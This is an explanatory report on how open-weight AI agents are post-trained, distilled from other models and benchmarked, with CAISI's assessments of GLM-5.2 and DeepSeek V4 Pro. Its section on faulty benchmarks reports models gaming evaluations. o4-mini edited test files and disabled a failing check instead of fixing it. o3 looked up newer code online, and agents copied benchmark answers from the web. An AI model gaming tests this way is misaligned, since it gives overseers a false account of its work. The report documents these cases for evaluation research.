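Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23.0 per cent to 27.0 with an improved form of GRPO and to 29.8 with SAO. The difference between the two methods is 14 tasks out of 500, and some of it could be due to chance. SAO also led by 4 points on BeyondAIME, a mathematics test that the team ran four times. Training collapsed after about 160 steps with standard GRPO but remained stable for around a thousand with SAO.

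SAO's disadvantage is that it depends on a good value model, which takes up memory and needs extensive training of its own. *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that neither SAO's value model nor the pipeline for building it is public. Outsiders know the method behind GLM-5.2 but, without these, cannot fully reproduce it.

Slow environments are a problem for any method. INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning used 60 servers, of which 44 generated attempts and 16 updated the weights. Each step took about 25 minutes, with a batch of 4,096 attempts. Prime Intellect loads new weights while attempts are still under way to avoid idle chips, so several versions of the model may contribute to one attempt. Without these mid-attempt updates, a step takes more than twice as long.

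Mixing model versions can destabilise training, because the program updates the current model using actions from an older one. Prime Intellect discards attempts that span more than eight versions. It also ignores any token whose probability under the current model is less than half or more than five times what it was when the token was generated. Meituan's training system, which runs up to 32,000 environments at once on about 400 machines, also mixes versions. The company says this is two to four times as fast as waiting for every attempt to finish.

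Long trajectories can also exceed the model's maximum input. Meituan has the model summarise earlier tool results whenever the input passes 80,000 tokens, and restarts the agent from the original question if it uses up its turns. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, this raised the score from 55.8 to as much as 73.1 per cent as the agent used more computation. Training the model to write better summaries added about 3 points, but most of the improvement came from how the harness managed the input.

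In real use, tools fail or return partial results, and users give unclear instructions. Meituan added such faults to the training environments, starting with mild ones and making them more severe as the model learned to handle them. It kept every task solvable so that the faults would not produce misleading rewards. The table shows the model's scores, in per cent, after fine-tuning and after each form of reinforcement learning. VitaBench is another test of agents that use tools in everyday services.

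| Test | Fine-tuning only | Training without faults | Training with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with added faults | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench with added faults | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Training in flawless environments improved the model much less on the faulty versions of the tests than on the ordinary ones. Adding faults to the training raised the scores on the faulty versions by 7.2 points for VitaBench and 4.9 for τ²-Bench, without lowering the ordinary scores. However, Meituan designed the faults for both training and testing, so the benefit could be smaller with faults it did not anticipate.

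### Two cases of the same base model with different post-training

INTELLECT-3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air share a base model, so comparing their scores shows the effect of different post-training. In Prime Intellect's tests, INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, against 82.0 for GLM-4.5-Air, and 69.3 against 61.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The gap was only about a point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The comparison leaves out agentic benchmarks, so it does not show whether INTELLECT-3 is the better agent.

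The work used 512 Nvidia H200 chips for two months, including trial runs. That is at most about 740,000 chip-hours, roughly a quarter of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took, though on a somewhat different chip. Scores were still rising when the company stopped. A well-funded outside team can evidently rival the original developer's post-training without paying for pretraining.

Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by keeping GLM-5.2's base model and substantially scaling up post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company applied GLM-5.2's recipe, including SAO, to a larger and more varied set of environments. In a launch post quoted by Constellation Research, Z.ai describes the new tasks as closer to real expert work than to coding exercises.

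Z.ai reported the following scores on its Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, although outside organisations ran two of the tests. All are percentages except GDPval-AA, which is a rating.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | Z.ai |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | Z.ai |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | Z.ai |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 48.2 | Z.ai |
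| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | Z.ai |
| Toolathlon Verified | 59.9 | 73.0 | The benchmark's evaluation service |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1508 | 1769 | Artificial Analysis |

The gains vary widely. GLM-5.3 scored six times as high as GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but its lead on Agents' Last Exam amounts to about five tasks out of 105. Z.ai's notes give detailed settings but do not make clear whether it tested GLM-5.2 under the same ones, which could affect the size of the gaps. The two externally run tests also show sizeable improvements, so differences in Z.ai's own settings are unlikely to explain all of the gains. The 50 per cent gain reported in TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) deserves less weight because that benchmark is internal to Z.ai.

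If the base model is unchanged, the whole improvement came from post-training. More environments, longer training and better rewards could all have contributed, but it is hard to tell which did because Z.ai has not disclosed the data specific to GLM-5.3.

Test results for one member of a family can go out of date without any new pretraining, and developers may not foresee all the changes. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3's cyber capability grew faster than it expected as post-training expanded, and the model's scores on exploitation tests more than doubled.

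### Missing accounts of safety training

Safety training for an agent could include tasks it should refuse, tool results containing hostile instructions it should ignore, and penalties for causing damage while reaching a correct result. Neither Meituan's report nor the main text of *INTELLECT-3* describes such training. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 does not mention safety training either, though it describes measures to protect benchmark scores from cheating.

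Meituan's training with faulty tools prepares the model for errors and missing information, but it does not replace training against attackers, who write instructions that look useful. Prime Intellect isolates the code that its agents run and can restrict their network access. This protects its machines during training but adds no safeguard to the model's weights.

The rewards may discourage refusal. Meituan ensures that its tool-use tasks are solvable, so an agent that declines one fails it. If other attempts in the group succeed, the refusal gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. Whether this carries over to harmful requests would have to be tested, but nothing in the published rewards would counteract it.

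Meituan may have done safety training that it left out of its report. Prime Intellect is less likely to have done so for INTELLECT-3, because it says it has published the complete recipe. Some of the conversations it used for fine-tuning came from a DeepSeek model and may have passed on that model's tendency to refuse certain requests. However, INTELLECT-3 lacks any refusal training that Z.ai gave GLM-4.5-Air, because that training came after the base model on which INTELLECT-3 was built. Publishing a base model therefore lets outsiders build a capable agent without first removing the developer's safeguards.

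## Training on the outputs of other models

INTELLECT-3 was trained partly on conversations that a DeepSeek model had produced. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but disputes arise when the teacher belongs to a competitor whose terms of service forbid distillation.

### From the teacher's attempts to the student's training data

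Fine-tuning an agent on a stronger model's successful trajectories is distillation. The student learns to predict the teacher's reasoning and tool calls, with the tool results included only as context.

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao et al., 2026) describes this process for a set of agents that Microsoft Research built with two American universities. For coding, the team used two open-weight teachers, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which made five attempts at each GitHub issue. The team then removed attempts that were longer than 64,000 tokens or contained invalid tool calls, which left 107,185 trajectories averaging 47.5 turns.

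About 30 per cent of these trajectories failed to fix the issue, but the team still trained the student on parts of them. The teacher rereads each failed attempt and estimates, step by step, how likely it was to succeed at that point. The student trains only on stretches where the estimate rises, such as those in which the agent finds the right file. Adding 32,536 such trajectories to a similar number of successful ones raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.3 to 61.2 per cent. Because this doubled the number of trajectories, the test doesn't show whether adding more successful ones would have helped just as much.

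Fine-tuning on the full collection raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's score from 22.0 to 62.1 per cent on the same benchmark and harness. In a simpler harness, fine-tuning on 512 trajectories was enough to reach 44 to 50 per cent.

### Training on the teacher's probabilities

A trajectory records only the tokens that the teacher chose. At each position, the teacher also computed a probability for every other token in its vocabulary, and a developer with access to these probabilities can train the student on them. In one version, on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempt and the teacher scores each token in it. Training reduces the average of this difference:

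log p_student − log p_teacher

The two terms are the log probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to a token the student generated. If the student assigns it a probability of 0.6 and the teacher assigns 0.15, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher assigns 0.9 instead, the difference is about −0.41, and training makes the token more likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO uses one score for the whole attempt.

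Peng and colleagues tried three variants with Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the student. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 61.4 per cent to between 65.2 and 66.1. Combining the best variant with a reward for passing the tests gave 69.3 per cent.

This method needs the teacher's weights, or an interface that returns the probability of any token the student writes. Anyone can use it with an open-weight teacher. Customers of a closed model usually receive only text, so disputes over closed models are mainly about training on that text.

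### Two developers that named their teachers

Orchard also includes a browser agent with 4 billion parameters. Its teacher was an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, which attempted 15,601 tasks on live websites four times each. GPT-4.1 judged the attempts from the answers and screenshots. Peng and colleagues then chose one group of tasks, many of them on popular websites, kept the shortest successful trajectory for each task and capped the number of tasks per site. This left 412 of the more than 62,000 attempts. They kept the set small because they expected that too much imitation would leave the student less able to improve through reinforcement learning.

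The student then went through reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 49.0 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 38.1 |
| After 412 trajectories | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
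| Teacher | 63.1 | 63.7 | 56.7 | 61.2 |

The student model outperformed a teacher almost 60 times its size, but only after reinforcement learning. A language model also judged the answers on these benchmarks, so part of the final gain may come from the student learning what such judges accept.

Thinking Machines Lab began Inkling's post-training by fine-tuning it on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Raschka. Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* also reported the use of Kimi data. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions synthetic data without naming Kimi as a source.

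The card lists Kimi K2.5's scores beside Inkling's. Inkling is slightly ahead on SWE-bench Verified (77.6 against 76.8 per cent) and well ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (63.8 against 51.3), but behind on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a test of expert knowledge (46.0 against 50.2). Inkling also had its own pretraining and a great deal of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these scores how much Kimi's outputs contributed to its performance.

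### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies got around this restriction by using resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought | Stated basis for naming the company |
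|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, answers that avoid censored topics | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

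The 107,185 trajectories in Orchard's coding data contain about 5.1 million turns, or about 48 each. If one exchange, meaning a request and a reply, corresponds to one turn, DeepSeek's exchanges would equal about 3,200 trajectories of that length, Moonshot's 72,000 and MiniMax's 274,000. Even 3,200 trajectories could be useful for fine-tuning, though not all the exchanges were part of agent trajectories.

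Anthropic published these totals, an account of its methods and an approximate example of a suspicious prompt, but not the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Its post contains no reply from the three companies. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI separately told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs. This gives the accusation against DeepSeek some support, although OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek.

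Both American companies sell models that compete with cheaper open-weight ones. Anthropic also supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and in its post it cites distillation as a reason to keep them. The accused companies have an interest in presenting their progress as their own work. These interests are a good reason to want an independent auditor to examine the account records, though they don't show whether the accusations are true.

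A second accusation followed Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Moonshot had not responded by the next day, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence.

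Timing is one objection to the claim. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) dates Fable's release to 1 July, only 15 days before Moonshot previewed K3. That leaves little time for large-scale distillation, but perhaps enough for a late round of fine-tuning. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models, which would support a charge of distillation but not the claim about Fable.

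K3 also sometimes claims to be Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found this in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The article also says that Beijing had earlier called such complaints by American companies groundless. Greenblatt's result suggests that K3's training data contained text from Claude. It can't show how Moonshot got the text, which could have come from answers that people posted online or shared in datasets.

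The case against Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is weaker. Graphistry, a data-analysis company that tested the model on security investigations, suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. The article gives no evidence beyond the model's performance, and models can reach similar scores independently. Graphistry also recommended GLM-5.2 for security work, so it was probably not trying to discredit the model. The blogger Zvi adds in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that the model often identifies itself as Claude and writes like it, but this evidence is open to the same doubt as it was for K3.

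Account records from Anthropic or OpenAI could show that a developer collected outputs, but confirming distillation also requires showing that the developer trained on them. Because K3's weights are open, Anthropic could measure the probability K3 assigns to the answers Claude gave the suspect accounts, and compare it with the probability K3 assigns to similar Claude answers that nobody outside the company has seen. A clear difference would be strong evidence of distillation, although later reinforcement learning might have made the difference harder to detect. The developer could settle the question more directly by giving an auditor access to its training data.

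### Familiar benchmarks and new tasks

The White House argued in an April 2026 memorandum that models distilled without permission match the original only on select benchmarks. Zvi likewise expects distilled models to do worse on uncommon tasks. This is plausible because developers train a distilled model on the original's outputs only for the tasks they chose.

GLM-5.2 seems to fit the memorandum's claim. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it performed significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark. However, a developer could produce the same gap without using another model's outputs, by training on tasks that resemble public benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), who quotes the memorandum, argues that its claim no longer consistently holds. He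 cites the cybersecurity results of GLM-5.1, an earlier model that some people believe Z.ai distilled from Opus 4.6. Each argument depends on an unproven allegation about how the model in question was made.

Orchard is better evidence, because its teachers are known. Training on the 412 trajectories closed 79 per cent of the gap between the browser agent and its teacher on WebVoyager, which covers 15 popular sites, but 47 per cent on Online-Mind2Web, which covers a much wider range of sites. Imitation alone therefore carried over less well to unfamiliar sites. After reinforcement learning, the agent outperformed its teacher on both benchmarks.

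The harness can matter more than the task. Peng and colleagues trained two coding agents on 12,000 successful trajectories each, with the same teacher and tasks but different harnesses. The first scored 57.9 per cent in its own harness and 19.0 in the other. The second fell from 53.5 to 28.0. The agents had learned to fix bugs, but much of their skill depended on the tool format. An agent trained on the full Orchard collection, which mixes both harnesses, scored 45.0 per cent in a third harness that was not in its training data.

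The coding agent did better on new tasks after more imitation. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends the test to other programming languages, it scored 22.0 per cent after training on 512 trajectories and 51.0 per cent after training on the full set. Reinforcement learning then added 6.7 points to the multilingual score of the agent trained on 512 trajectories but slightly lowered that of the agent trained on the full set, so heavy imitation may limit what later training can add. Attributing poor performance on new tasks to distillation itself would require a comparison with a model trained on the same tasks without a teacher, which none of these experiments includes.

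The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a similar explanation for why K3 did far worse than the leading American models in government tests of offensive cyber skills, despite strong general scores. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with cyber attacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples. K3 could have learned Claude's general coding skills from such a dataset without learning its offensive cyber skills.

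The Decoder's explanation fits the results, but so do others. Moonshot may have trained K3 on few offensive tasks. GLM-5.3's cyber scores more than doubled as Z.ai expanded post-training, so a weakness in this area need not come from a teacher model's filters. A better test would compare K3's scores on security tasks that Claude's classifiers block with its scores on equally difficult tasks that they allow. Much lower scores on the blocked tasks would support The Decoder's explanation.

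### Whether refusals carry over

Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, but offers no measurements. There is good reason to expect this for agents, because a refusal does not complete the task, so a developer that keeps only successful trajectories discards it. The student also does not inherit classifiers that run outside the teacher's weights. These classifiers keep some dangerous answers out of the student's training data, which is the basis of The Decoder's argument, but the student can still learn general coding skills that are useful to an attacker.

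A developer can also use a teacher to shape how the student handles sensitive subjects. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from them. A developer could likewise transfer refusals deliberately by including them in the data.

Inkling can be roughly compared with Kimi K2.5, one of its teachers. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, which tests resistance to harmful requests, Inkling scored 78.0 per cent and Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1. On the benign part, which checks that a model still answers harmless requests, Inkling scored 95.9 per cent and Kimi K2.5 scored 98.3. Both scored about 99 per cent on StrongREJECT, another test of refusals, which is too close to the maximum to show much difference between them.

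Inkling evidently does not share Kimi's weakness on FORTRESS. But Thinking Machines Lab also used other teachers and took steps to reduce risks, so we can't tell from the scores what Inkling inherited and what the company added. In a controlled test, researchers would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same tasks, using trajectories from teachers that refuse at different rates. They would include the refusals in the training data for only one set of copies, then give every copy the same harmful requests.

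## Measuring what an open-weight agent can do

An agent's benchmark score is usually the share of a set of tasks that it completes. The score depends on the model's weights, the harness, the token budget and the software that runs the model. The developer of a hosted model chooses many of these for its customers, but users of an open-weight model choose for themselves, so an evaluator first has to decide which configuration to test.

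### From a task to a score

SWE-bench Verified draws its GitHub issues from 12 popular code projects. Much as in INTELLECT-3's training environments, the agent works in a container with a copy of the project until it submits its changes or runs out of budget. A program then restores the original test files, runs the relevant tests and records whether they pass. Because the test files are restored, an agent gains nothing by tampering with them. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini edited test files eight times in 498 tasks, with no effect on its score.

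CAISI runs such tests with Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. It uses Inspect's built-in ReAct agent, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. For SWE-bench Verified, each attempt has a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each piece of text once, while total input counts it again every time the harness resends the conversation. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns, writes 20,000 tokens and reads 80,000 tokens of code and test results. Its total input might come to 2.5 million tokens. The attempt would use 88,400 weighted tokens (20,000 for output, 18,400 for unique input and 50,000 for total input), less than a fifth of the budget. A model that reasons at great length could use up the budget before it finishes.

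Evaluators also choose how many attempts to allow and how to combine the results. Raoof and colleagues ran every task three times and reported the average. Others report pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If an agent has a 40 per cent chance of success on each attempt, its average score is 40 per cent, but its pass@3 is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. The chance that all three attempts succeed is only 6 per cent. An attacker who can easily retry has a success rate close to pass@3, but a shop that lets the agent change bookings needs it to succeed every time.

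The number of tasks limits how precise a score can be. If an agent completes a proportion p of n tasks, the standard error is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent on the 489 SWE-bench tasks that CAISI used, which gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, matching CAISI's figure. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5.3 points, so a five-point lead could easily be due to chance. Running each task more times reduces the noise from the model's randomness, but not the uncertainty from having only 89 tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can misstate this uncertainty.

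### Saturated and faulty benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it can no longer separate them. SWE-bench Verified, the usual test of software repair, is nearing that point. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, that model scored 56.2 per cent and the older DeepSeek-R1 scored 25.4. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 had reached 75.3 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 89.6. Some of the rise may come from changes in CAISI's settings between the two evaluations.

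SWE-bench Verified also has loopholes, because developers fixed all of its issues long ago and the fixes are public. Some of its task containers included later versions of the code in the project history, where an agent could read them. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes a search of CAISI's old logs for this and other shortcuts. OpenAI's o3 looked up newer code online in two of 498 tasks. In five others, o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. In one case, it disabled a check that was failing when it should not have, instead of correcting it. Hamin and Edelman estimate that cheating produced at least 0.3 per cent of the results on SWE-bench Verified. That is too little to explain large differences between models, though newer models may be better at finding shortcuts. On CVE-Bench, a cyber benchmark, the figure was 4.8 per cent. CAISI has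 since decided to run its coding tests without internet access.

The command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 are handwritten and range from system administration to biology and machine learning. The benchmark's designers have had to make it harder as models improved. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored about 60 points lower on version 3.0 than on version 2.1. Comparing models on the public leaderboard is risky because developers submit their own results and use different harnesses.

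Tests of web research, such as BrowseComp and GAIA, consist of questions with short answers that are easy to check. An evaluator has to run them online, so an agent can find a site that hosts the benchmark and copy the answer. Hamin and Edelman note that Scale AI has reported agents doing this. Blocking the known sites helps only until someone posts another copy.

A computer-use agent works from screenshots and outputs clicks and keystrokes. The browser tests that Peng and colleagues used for Orchard evaluate this kind of agent. Their weak points are the judge, which is a language model, and the websites, which may change between evaluations. Running applications in a virtual machine and checking the resulting files avoids both problems but covers fewer of the sites that people use.

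### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The table shows some of its scores in per cent, with standard errors for the tests most relevant here.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
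|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience (public) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The last three are question-and-answer tests in science and mathematics. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, and all four models solve nearly all of them, so it gives little evidence about which is best.

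In PortBench, CAISI's own benchmark, the agent has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. CAISI runs hidden tests on the new version and reports the percentage that pass, so an incomplete rewrite still earns some credit. CAISI has never published the tasks, so no developer can have trained on them.

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. One would expect this pattern if Z.ai had trained the model on the answers to SWE-bench Verified, which is public. Such training is a real possibility, since Z.ai did not name the repositories behind GLM-5's GitHub data.

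Opus 4.8 complicates the explanation because it is a closed American model and shows a similar drop. It beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but loses to it by 17 points on PortBench. Comparing percentages can also mislead, because a few points near the top of the scale can represent as large a difference in ability as many points in the middle. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, allow a fairer comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds are 0.753 / 0.247, or 3.0, for GLM-5.2 and 6.8 for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, they are 0.72 and 1.54. Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests.

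Measured this way, GLM-5.2 is no further behind Opus 4.8 on the private test than on the public one. Against GPT-5.5, the ratio grows from 1.4 to 5.0. The calculation is rough because PortBench gives partial credit, but it shows that the size of the apparent contamination depends heavily on the comparison model.

Narrow training on tasks that resemble SWE-bench could also produce this gap, without any leaked answers. Rewriting a whole program takes longer and demands more planning than fixing one issue, and GPT-5.5 may be better at it. CAISI's harness or its limit of a million weighted tokens for PortBench may have suited some models more than others. A new set of issue-fixing tasks from repositories that have always been private would help separate these explanations. If GLM-5.2 did much worse on those tasks than on SWE-bench Verified while other models did not, contamination or narrow training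 would be the more likely cause. If its score stayed about the same, the gap would come from the kind of work.

Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on "standard coding benchmarks" at similar token consumption. That ranking can be true even though GLM-5.2 fell well short of Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 had scored 60 per cent, about the same as Opus 4.8. The private PortBench result is probably the better guide for someone choosing a coding agent, although one benchmark covers only one kind of project.

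Results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro show a similar split. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro (2026) placed it about eight months behind. V4 Pro did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where it scored 46 per cent to Opus 4.6's 63. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad.

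### From scores to a lag in months

To sum up a model's ability in one number, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model completes the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the probability that the model solves the task is 50 per cent. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the results. CAISI's fit for GLM-5.2 used 15 benchmarks and 35 models. Because the fit accounts for task difficulty, CAISI can compare models tested on different benchmarks without penalising those tested only on hard ones.

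CAISI scores ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of completing a task by ten. If one model completes a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and completes it about 91 per cent of the time. In the V4 evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should complete about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro completes half the time.

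CAISI measures a model's lag by finding when American models had the same ability. V4 Pro, from April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, from August 2025, so its lag was eight months. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so its lag was about six months. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2's nearest match was Opus 4.6, which is slightly newer than GPT-5.2.

The statistical uncertainty in these lags is small. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, which is about two weeks of progress at that rate.

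The choice of benchmarks matters much more. The formula assumes that one model's advantage over another, measured in odds, is the same on every task. This does not hold for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Their odds ratio is 1.4 on SWE-bench Verified, or about 60 points, and 5.0 on PortBench, or about 280 points. At 54 points a month, the lag is about one month on SWE-bench Verified and five months on PortBench. In the V4 evaluation, CAISI weighted five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. This is reasonable, but different weights would have produced a different lag.

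Other groups have made their own estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has an index that also uses item response theory, as *How far do open weights trail the frontier* notes. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses scores from the company Artificial Analysis to find the earliest closed model that did as well as each open one. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each score threshold on 17 benchmarks.

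| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, matched to GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | Average from January to May 2026 | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, matched to GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

GLM-5.2 appears twice, with lags of about six months and 3.4 months. The LessWrong post suggests one reason for the difference, since it finds a lag nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. It attributes this to open-weight developers filtering out test material less thoroughly or training more directly for the tests. The post also notes that private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and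 those companies may run the models badly. That objection doesn't apply to CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own cloud servers.

Months are also an awkward unit for the lag, because closed models improve in jumps. Epoch AI gives the average gap as 8 points on its index and compares that to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, about twice Epoch's average lag. GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, almost exactly matching GPT-5, which was eight months older. Kimi K2.6 came out two weeks after GLM-5.1 and scored 151.6, roughly midway between GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then only five months old. A couple of index points can change the lag by three months, and Epoch's uncertainty interval for K2.6 is almost 11 points wide.

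It is less certain that the gap is growing than that it exists. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, a small change for such a noisy measure. The LessWrong post finds that the gap has grown since DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025. In *Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo 2.5, GLM-5.1 & others*, Brand and Lambert (2026) point out that CAISI's trend lines also diverge. However, the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap in cyber capabilities is narrowing. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi guesses that the gap for Kimi K3 is six months, and at least four.

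All these figures give the age of the closed models that today's open models equal. They don't show how long open models will take to match today's best closed models, which nobody can measure until it happens.

### How the same weights produce different scores

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 at 16 bits per parameter and in a version quantised to 8 bits. The weights of a model with 753 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.3, take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits and about 750 gigabytes at 8 bits. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that one to customers.

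Lower precision slightly changes every number in the model and could make it worse. CAISI therefore repeated two of Z.ai's own tests, GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, and got the same results. This rules out gross errors in the setup, but it is weaker evidence about agents, because both tests consist of single questions. Over a task of 100 steps, even a small increase in the chance of a malformed tool call at each step could matter. If the chance were 0.1 per cent per step, about 10 per cent of attempts would contain at least one such error. Repeating one of Z.ai's agentic tests as well would be a better check. Users with less memory may also run the model at below 8 bits, and CAISI's scores do not cover those versions.

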